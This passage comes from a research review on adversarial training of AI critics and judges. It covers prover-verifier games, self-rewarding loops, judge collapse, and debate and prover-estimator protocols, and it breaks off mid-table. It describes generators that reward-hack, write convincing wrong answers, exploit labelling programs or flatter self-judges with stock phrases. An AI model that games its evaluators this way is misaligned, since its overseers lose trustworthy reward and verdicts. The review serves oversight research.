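2. A much larger prover trains against this verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. An answer key determines which solutions are correct.
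3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights.

In the sneaky role, the prover searches directly for the verifier's errors, rather than leaving them to turn up during ordinary training. Over successive rounds, the prover took longer to find convincing wrong solutions.

To check whether the verifiers had improved, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to attack them, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Two of the attacks still worked against a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until the last of the five rounds. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to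 itself, though they can't rule out a poor choice of settings.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to produce solutions that people could check. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's.

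The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check in later rounds. By the end they were about as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that having one model solve the problem freely and a second rewrite the solution for readers might reduce the tax.

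Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary training against a critic. The prover was assigned no role and trained only to raise the verifier's score, until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The researchers then added correct and incorrect solutions from throughout that run to the verifier's data and began another round. The collapse in correctness generally came later in each new round, and some verifiers eventually lasted 8,000 steps without it. Retraining on true labels therefore delayed over-optimisation, but getting the necessary examples required letting the prover fail badly in each round. In a pilot study, human checkers found the later provers' solutions no easier to judge.

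A critic can also mark each step of a solution instead of the whole, in which case it is called a process reward model. Labeling its training data takes people a lot of time. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, avoided this by having a generator alter correct steps from reference solutions. The generator earns 1 if it makes a step wrong and the critic accepts it, 0 if the critic catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The critic trains on correct steps and on errors from current and past generators.

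The researchers used the finished critic to help other language models choose between next steps. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, but their scores for four solvers on five maths benchmarks give an average gain of only about 2.3 points. They also used the critic as the reward for training a 12-billion-parameter solver, which then scored 86.8% on a maths test, compared with 80.0% when the reward was for correct final answers. This solver was a different model from the generator that had trained the critic, so some of the critic's skill carried over to a new generator.

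In this method, a program labels each altered step by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. If the program wrongly marks a valid rewording as an error, the generator earns 1 for a correct step and the critic loses a point for accepting it. The generator could therefore learn to exploit the labelling program instead of the critic. The critic also learns little about mistakes that the generator rarely makes. Juneja and colleagues found that the critic often failed to flag solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions.

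### An outside validator

Checking every claim in a long text takes a lot of work, and nobody can test a program on every possible input. *RLAC* (2025) trains an adversary, which it calls the critic, to choose what to check. A separate validator does the checking. For a biography, the adversary picks one claim that is likely to be false, and the validator compares it with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the adversary gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.

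One check can be enough because a single false claim makes the biography wrong. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, one of them false. Checking one claim at random finds the error 5% of the time. An adversary that picks the false claim 80% of the time does nearly as well as checking all 20, while using the validator once instead of 20 times.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way raised the share of correct claims in its eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

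To test whether the adversary needed to keep learning, the researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and a frozen adversary. They also replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen adversary | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Retrained adversary | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
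| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With a frozen adversary, a slightly higher share of the generator's claims were correct, but this was because it made fewer claims, including fewer correct ones. With a retrained adversary, it made about five more claims per biography, nearly four of them correct. Which result is better depends on how much a reader minds errors. When the validator's verdicts were random, the generator did slightly worse than with no training, so an adversary doesn't help without a reliable validator.

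The adversary's success rate is clearer evidence for retraining. The frozen adversary was soon picking claims that were true about 81% of the time, so the generator had learned to avoid the errors that the adversary looked for. When the adversary was retrained, this figure rose more slowly and was about 60% after 16 rounds.

A similar test on programming showed the same pattern. The share of the frozen adversary's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the retrained adversary's share stayed above 39%. The generator's final scores differed much less. On the HumanEval benchmark, it scored 93.3% with the retrained adversary and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

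In the biography experiments, *RLAC* used the same fact-checking system to train the generators and to measure the results. A false claim that this system accepts would therefore raise both the reward and the reported accuracy.

### Replacing the critic only when a better one appears

Continuous retraining makes progress hard to measure because the scoring standard keeps changing. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) instead divide training into periods called epochs. Their system leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches for better versions of the software around it, including the agent that does a task and the evaluator that judges the result.

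Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents. Meanwhile, the search develops challengers and tests them on held-out examples with true labels, such as human decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the evaluator only if it does better on these examples. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

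A challenger might win by luck, particularly if it has judged only a few examples, so the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. The estimate for an evaluator with S correct and F incorrect verdicts is a low percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how accurate the evaluator might be. At the 5th percentile, an evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 85 out of 100 gets about 0.78 and wins. Iacob and colleagues show that if every estimate is within η of the true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

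One study compared a search whose evaluators evolve with a similar search whose evaluators stay fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the evolving search's best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the fixed search. These rates match 23 and 21 successes out of 28, or 46 and 42 out of 56, so the gap may be only a few tasks. Both searches scored programs with real tests, but the evolving search added a code reviewer that changed over time. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having a reviewer rather than from replacing it.

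The results for writing mathematical proofs are mixed. At a similar search cost, the new system's prover and the fixed search's prover both averaged 3.73 points out of 7. A longer search produced a prover that averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for olympiad problems. But the standard errors are about 0.4, and one of the three graders came from the new system. Without that grader, the prover from the longer search averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system averaged 4.08.

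In paper writing, four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed search at a similar cost. The reviewers had very different standards, with individual acceptance rates ranging from 2% to 81%. No human reviewer read the papers, so the increase could mean that the papers were better or that they were better suited to automated reviewers.

### Does the hacking just become subtler?

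Retraining might remove only the crude exploits and leave both sides with errors that the critic can't detect and its labels don't reveal. The prover–verifier experiments support part of this objection. In early rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but in later rounds they often contained a single flaw, such as a phrase translated into the wrong equation. GPT-4 still gave the worst part of each solution a very low mark, but it gave the other parts higher marks than before. Human checkers also became less accurate at judging these solutions, although this was a pilot study with design flaws.

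However, the sneaky prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions, and the helpful prover became more accurate over the same rounds. The verifier also improved. Kirchner and colleagues gave it equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the current helpful prover, and the solution it scored highest was correct more often in later rounds. If training had only taught the helpful prover to make its mistakes harder to detect, the verifier should have done worse on this test.

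The test-editing experiment is also evidence against the objection. The original tests played no part in the training reward, and the generator passed them three times as often after training. In both experiments, the researchers could check correctness in a way the generator couldn't influence. The paper-writing experiment had no such check, and the biography experiment used its training validator as the final judge. Neither could have detected errors that the critic and its source of correction both missed.

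Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks on the verifiers, which stopped after 8,000 steps, were far from exhaustive. Longer training might reveal subtler exploits.

### How many true labels does each method need?

The methods need very different kinds of outside information, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Outside information | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | About 23,000 melodies with chords | Examples for the discriminator |
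| Damani and colleagues | 15,000 to 25,000 example answers per task | Examples for the discriminator |
| Kirchner and colleagues | An answer to every problem, including 100,000 synthetic ones | Labels for every solution |
| Juneja and colleagues | A worked solution to every training problem | Labels for every altered step |
| *RLAC* | 38,000 to 77,000 fact checks, or 192,000 program tests | A verdict on each chosen claim or test |
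| Iacob and colleagues | Human decisions on papers and grades for proofs | Choosing between evaluators |
| *DynamicRubric* | Ranked lists of answers | Checking that criteria favour better answers |

A program can use an answer key to label any number of new solutions, so Kirchner and colleagues could label every solution in every round. But a designer who has a key for every problem could also reward correct answers directly, which is how Kirchner and colleagues trained their most accurate prover. They trained a verifier as well so that the solutions would be easier to check. They leave problems without known answers to future work, and Damani and colleagues do the same for tasks with few examples.

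When people label the new outputs, the number of labels needed depends on how common a flaw has become. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw at least once, they must check about 3/q outputs, where q is the share that contain it. That is 60 outputs for a flaw in 5% of them and 3,000 for a flaw in 0.1%. A critic needs more than one example to learn from, but a few hundred labels per round could plausibly correct a common exploit. Rare exploits would have to become more common before a sample of that size revealed them.

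The Red Queen Gödel Machine can reuse one set of labels because it needs them only to compare evaluators. This saves labelling but brings back distribution shift, since the labelled examples don't change as the agents do. In the paper-writing experiment, a reviewer that the fixed search had selected using human decisions accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds of paper and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But nobody had checked whether the collected papers deserved rejection, and equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones.

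## What happens when the generator and the critic learn only from each other?

Human labels are expensive, and people may be unable to judge the work of systems more capable than they are. Some researchers have therefore let a language model mark its own answers and train on the marks. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answer that scored highest on average with the one that scored lowest. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

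After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. The model also became a slightly better judge, ordering pairs of answers as people did 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

But the loop also relied on people and another model. Before it began, the model had learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, selected because they agreed with human rankings. The judging examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, a much larger gain than the 3 points from self-training. Another model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each training run.

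The answers also more than doubled in average length, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. But accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% during self-training. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a rerun with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in which the judge's agreement with people rose from 62.8% to 64.1% after two rounds, then fell to 61.5% after four.

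There is a theoretical reason to expect some improvement without outside information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified loop in which a model's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. With unlimited data, each round raises every answer's probability to a fixed power above 1 and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the power is 2, and a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. After three rounds, it gives the first wrong answer 98% of the time and the correct one less than 2%.

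If the correct answer had started at 50%, the same process would have made the model almost always right. Self-training can raise test scores by making a model more consistent, if its most likely answers are usually correct. Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. But they define the optimal answer as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so their guarantees concern consistency, not truth.

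### When the judge shares the generator's weights

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangers of having a model judge itself. One is that the judge has the same blind spots as the writer. A model is often most overconfident about the answers it finds easiest to write, so it may approve the mistakes it tends to make.

The other danger comes from the shared weights. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y) and scores it s(y), its average score is Σ p(y)s(y). A small training step changes this average by about

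Σ Δp(y) s(y) + Σ p(y) Δs(y).

The first sum is the effect of writing different answers, and the second is the effect of scoring the same answers differently. With a separate, fixed critic, the second sum is zero. When one set of weights both writes and scores the answers, the average score can rise because the critic has become more lenient.

Dash and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and required words. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist. The model being trained then judged whether its own responses met each item, and its reward was the share of items it marked "yes". Without safeguards, its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the model comes to approve almost everything it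 writes, so the reward no longer separates good responses from bad ones.

To prevent the collapse, they also trained the model as a judge on checklist items with known labels. They added items from the model's own recent answers, but only when repeated votes on an item were fairly one-sided. A penalty discouraged yes votes on disputed items in answers that had failed at least one item. With all these measures and eight votes per item, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. One standard error is about 2 points with 541 test prompts, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much each measure contributed.

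The gain was also smaller than a better judge could produce. A separate judge with 20 billion parameters raised accuracy to 84.2% in a longer run. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, practically where it began. Freezing the judge stops it from becoming more lenient but doesn't remove the blind spots it shares with the generator.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured the two dangers separately. They studied networks that both generate images and answer questions about them. The reward was how strongly the network favoured "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. In some runs the judge kept its original weights, and in others it shared the generator's changing weights. The training algorithm treated each score as a fixed number, so it never adjusted the judge to raise the score,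 and a shared judge could change only as a side effect of changes to the generator.

| Judge | Change in GenEval | Change in DPG-Bench | Judge's AUC on fixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | −7.6 points | −3.0 points | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Shared | −9.4 points | −3.9 points | 0.81 → 0.63 |

Scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench, which measure how well pictures match their prompts, fell while the network's own score rose. Most of the drop occurred even with a frozen judge, so the generator was mainly exploiting flaws the judge already had. Sharing weights made the drop worse and left the judge much less able to tell good matches from bad ones. The pictures still looked natural and varied, but they drifted from their prompts, and in one case a white truck became a van.

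Chen and Pan then tried updating a frozen judge between rounds, using its own labels for the latest pictures. After each update, its rank correlation with three independent scoring models recovered briefly, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. The judge's own labels repeated its mistakes. Outside scores worked better. In runs where the judge was frozen after a short warm-up, the GenEval score fell from 49.5% to 44.9% without them, but rose to 54.4% when the three independent models scored one picture in 16.

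Training one model as both generator and critic can go wrong even when true labels are available for everything. *V₁* (2026) trains a model to write programs and to compare them, and real tests determine the reward for both. It warns that the critic can end up giving every program a middling score, and prevents this by rewarding only scores near the correct end of the scale. If the critic also trains on pairs of wrong programs, the model may start writing empty programs because they are easy to judge correctly.

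### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Zhou tested a self-judging loop with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, graded them without an answer key and trained on its verdicts with DPO. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a short trace. This kept its accuracy low, so there were many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

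On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy on the hidden anchor, Zhou's separate check against known answers, went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy therefore grew from 51 to 74 percentage points. In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't clearly change.

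A more lenient judge could have produced the same figures, so Zhou also had the original model judge answers from before and after training. On 128 problems, the original model's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, which shows that the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

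As a control, Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap then moved by less than a point and accuracy rose by 3 points. This shows that the judge's verdicts, rather than DPO itself, caused the inflation. It also shows that so little training could not have raised accuracy by much, even with perfect labels. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weaker evidence against self-judging than the rising false-positive rate.

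Zhou showed the answers to judges that had not been used in training. The last column below gives the increase as a share of the largest possible increase, which is how Wang measured depth of exploitation in the experiments with fixed judges.

| Judge | False-positive rate, before → after | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 0.60 |
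| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.20 |

In its best run, the panel of three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, and its average over three runs was 65%. Many of the errors were new to all three judges. The whole panel began to accept 255 answers after training, and 117 of them were to problems on which no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

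Wang showed a Llama judge answers that had fooled Qwen judges and found values from about 0 to 0.36. Zhou's 0.17 for Llama falls within that range, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Gemma was much easier to fool, but it had already accepted 76% of wrong answers before training. Using a judge from another family may help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the judge.

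When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3 14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

When the model was allowed to reason, the gap after self-training was much smaller, at 8.6 points in a single run on related maths problems. The judge was still unreliable, accepting 54% of wrong answers. The gap was small only because the model was right about 84% of the time, which left few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

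Self-judging doesn't always lead to this kind of inflation. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs the gap grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63, but in the other two the judge's acceptance rate didn't rise.

### Answering before judging

Zhou's Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the model's answer. When it could see the answer and was told to recompute it and reject it if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing the two. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

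Suppose a judge works out its own answer independently of the one it is marking, and accepts only if the two match. A wrong answer can then pass only if the judge has made a mistake and arrived at the same wrong answer. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the problems the generator got wrong.

Here the limit is about 7%. The judge told to recompute exceeded it tenfold, so its calculations can't have been independent of the answer it was shown. It probably read the proposed solution and followed the same steps. Zhou proves that if a judge exceeds the limit by Δ, its own answer carries at least 2Δ² nats of information about the answer it was shown. With Δ = 0.719 − 0.07, that is at least 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits.

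Requiring a Llama judge to answer first also lowered its false-positive rate, to 3.5%. Using the method as a training reward prevented the inflation as well. In that version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Accuracy again stayed roughly flat.

The protection depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. A judge that solves 40% of the problems could accept wrong answers on up to 60% of them, though the rate would usually be lower because two wrong answers often differ. Zhou also tested the method on programming problems, where a judge picked the best of 16 programs. Having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap for Qwen3 8B from 38 to 23 points but increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong.

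The maths experiment gave the judge an unusually large advantage over the generator. Both were the same model, but the judge was allowed to reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the generator was not and solved about 21%. The judge would not have this advantage if the generator worked on problems near the limit of the judge's ability. The method also needs final answers that can be compared exactly, which essays and most proofs don't have.

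### A few true answers

Self-judging looked much better in the early stages of training in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model wrote step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems, then judged each one by answering "Is the answer correct?" Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the answer key. At this stage, results were similar whether the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model or changed with the generator.

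The model improved so quickly that it probably had most of the necessary skill already. If so, judging its own solutions could favour the better ones, as the theory of Fu and colleagues would suggest.

When the researchers continued training well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, and they repeated the final answer many times or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with the statements they are shown.

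This collapse also shows that high accuracy doesn't necessarily keep protecting a model as training continues. Zhou estimates the largest possible gap from the generator's accuracy before training, assuming that self-training leaves accuracy unchanged. Here the model had passed 90%, so the gap could not have exceeded 10 points at that point, but further training lowered accuracy and made a larger gap possible.

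The researchers then showed the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the same long training when the judge saw answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw answers to 1%. The researchers' explanation is that these problems anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The logarithmic reward may also help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% when the judge has no key, but a wrong answer containing the phrase gets only 0.1% when the judge has the key. The phrase then raises the reward by log(0.99/0.9) = 0.095 on ordinary problems and lowers it by log(0.9/0.001) = 6.8 on problems with a key. Once more than about 1.4% of the problems have a key, the phrase lowers the average reward. These probabilities are invented, but they show how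 a large penalty on rare problems can outweigh a small gain on all the others. A judge that only accepted or rejected answers would need many more problems with a key.

The generator also mustn't be able to tell which problems have an answer key, or it could use the phrase only on the others. In this experiment it couldn't tell, because only the judge's prompt contained the correct answer. Both this experiment and Chen and Pan's checked a random or changing selection of outputs during training. An anchor that covers only easy or recognisable cases would probably protect less.

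### A judge that kept improving

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a judge can usefully learn inside the loop. In this system, a challenger writes tasks that are hard for a solver, a judge scores the solver's answers, and the solver learns to score well. Between rounds, the judge learns from new pairs of answers.

Which answer in a pair counts as better depends on how the answers were produced, not on the judge's own scores. In half the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

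The system improved through all ten rounds of the main experiment, which used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as challenger and solver. With a fixed judge, it improved at a similar pace for three rounds and then stalled.

| | Tests with automatic checks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Evolving judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The first column includes maths tests with known answers, so at least part of the improvement is real. Language models judged the open-ended tasks, so the larger difference in the second column is harder to interpret. The fixed judge alone produced about four fifths of the total gain in the first column and three fifths in the second. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as challenger and solver, the whole system gained only 1.9 points in the first column and 0.4 in the second.

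Chu and colleagues' description of J-Zero as starting "from zero data" applies only to the training loop. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data curated by people and AI systems. It scored 92.6% on RM-Bench, an outside test of reward models, before the first round and 94.0% after ten. The largest gains were on pairs where the worse answer had the more polished style. Most of the judge's ability still came from the earlier preference data.

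The rules for labelling pairs also contain outside information, since they rely on the designers' belief that solvers answer better than challengers and that splitting up a task helps. To check the rules, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. Its choices matched the first rule 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% in later rounds. They matched the second rule only 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong, but 70% to 80% in later rounds. The judge took only eight training steps per round, and a strong starting judge could presumably withstand some bad early labels.

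J-Zero also avoided one danger of self-judging. Its judge and solver had separate weights, so updates to the solver couldn't raise its score by making the judge more lenient. Chu and colleagues tried a smaller judge, but it came from the same family of trained reward models. They did not test a judge that had never learned from outside preferences, so J-Zero is good evidence that a competent judge can keep up with an improving solver, but not that a generator and critic can produce a competent judge on their own.

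### Competition and the choice of standard

One proposal for overseeing more capable systems relies on competition to improve the critic. The critic would start from a fixed set of human examples of good behaviour. The generator would keep trying to fool it, and each attempt would become a new example of what to reject. The critic would also receive extra training to keep it ahead of the generator. This endless supply of increasingly subtle bad examples is meant to push the critic towards what people really want.

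A commenter objected that many standards can fit the first examples, and that nothing in the competition makes the critic settle on the right one. Suppose every good example given to a maths marker is correct and also checks each step. The marker could learn to look for correctness or for checks. If the solver writes a wrong solution full of checks, adding it to the bad examples rules out checks as the standard. But if the solver writes a correct solution without checks and the system also treats it as a bad example, this rules out correctness instead.

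Someone has to know which of the generator's outputs are bad. If the system automatically rejects every output, the critic learns to recognise whatever sets the generator's work apart from the original examples, including harmless differences and improvements.

The proposal's author replied that GANs come close to the distribution of real images through competition, although the pictures still have flaws. But a GAN is meant to produce images that resemble real ones, so its examples define the target. Examples of good behaviour only illustrate what people want, and a critic that always detects the generator's tricks could still apply a standard the designers never intended.

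## Does adding an opponent that argues back make correct answers win?

In debate, the judge also reads an opponent's case against the generator's answer. Checking the errors the opponent points out should be easier than finding them unaided.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate game for training systems whose work people can't check unaided. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. After training, users need only the answer and can skip the debate.

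The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, a problem the judge might never have thought of. The second may reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because it covers only the line of argument that the agents dispute, leaving out considerations such as beaches and temperatures.

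An opponent can greatly reduce the work a judge must do to catch a false answer. Suppose an agent claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It must state how many lie in each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong half, the agent splits it again, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether that one number is prime.

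Irving and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let H be a judge that can carry out any efficient check, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Without an opponent, the generator needs an answer x that H accepts. With an opponent, the answer has to survive every possible reply y:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further turn in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the kind of statement the judge can decide. With polynomially many turns, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opponent, the judge can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions it can check directly.

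The theorem assumes that both players play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments. One of their worries is that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with a judge trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. The players also couldn't lie about the pixels, whereas an agent that argues in words can invent evidence.

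### Arguments too complicated to refute

Real players may miss flaws that perfect players would find. Suppose a dishonest agent supports a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither agent can tell which. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false, but it has to name the faulty step, and a guess succeeds 1% of the time. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in debate experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest agent can use such arguments to force a draw.

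*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by using debates that the honest side can win with limited computation. But the agents must then write out the whole argument in a form a person can judge, so the debate is no longer short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes the opponent's job. One player, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

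In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. Exactly one step is false, so these estimates are right on average, and a prover that doesn't know which one is false can't pick out a bad estimate. But 99% per step isn't enough to support a conclusion that needs all 100 steps, because the 1% chances of error can add up to 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover in this way, using computation comparable to the prover's.

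The same tactic also defeats a correct argument that needs all 100 steps. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. For example, suppose a conclusion needs any 90 of the 100 steps, and each step is given a probability of 99%. One step fails on average, so the chance that 11 or more fail, which would defeat the conclusion, is at most 1 in 11. The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it.

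The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post announcing the work, Barnes praised the formal result but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems fair, because the theorem doesn't show how many of the arguments people care about are stable.

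Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the protocol on questions about long passages, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model supplied the true labels for the subclaims. The estimator learned directly from these labels, and the prover learned by reinforcement learning. According to the abstract, the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

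The measurements suggest that learning barely started. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's KL divergence from its starting point remained almost flat, meaning the prover had hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim and the estimator answered close to 50% every time. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the theory. The results are evidence that small models can't yet play this game, but they reveal little about what capable models would learn from it.

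### Training with and without an opponent

The most informative experiment so far uses a much simpler debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

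The generator writes a solution, the opponent writes a short critique, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the generator earns the share r of votes that go to it, while the opponent earns 1 − r. One model plays both roles, and each player can reason privately before writing. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement, whereas the prover–verifier games also used true labels in training.

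They measured reward hacking by tracking the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. They also trained one generator directly on the true answers, as a rough upper limit.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Judge's correlation with truth | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls steadily | Falls |
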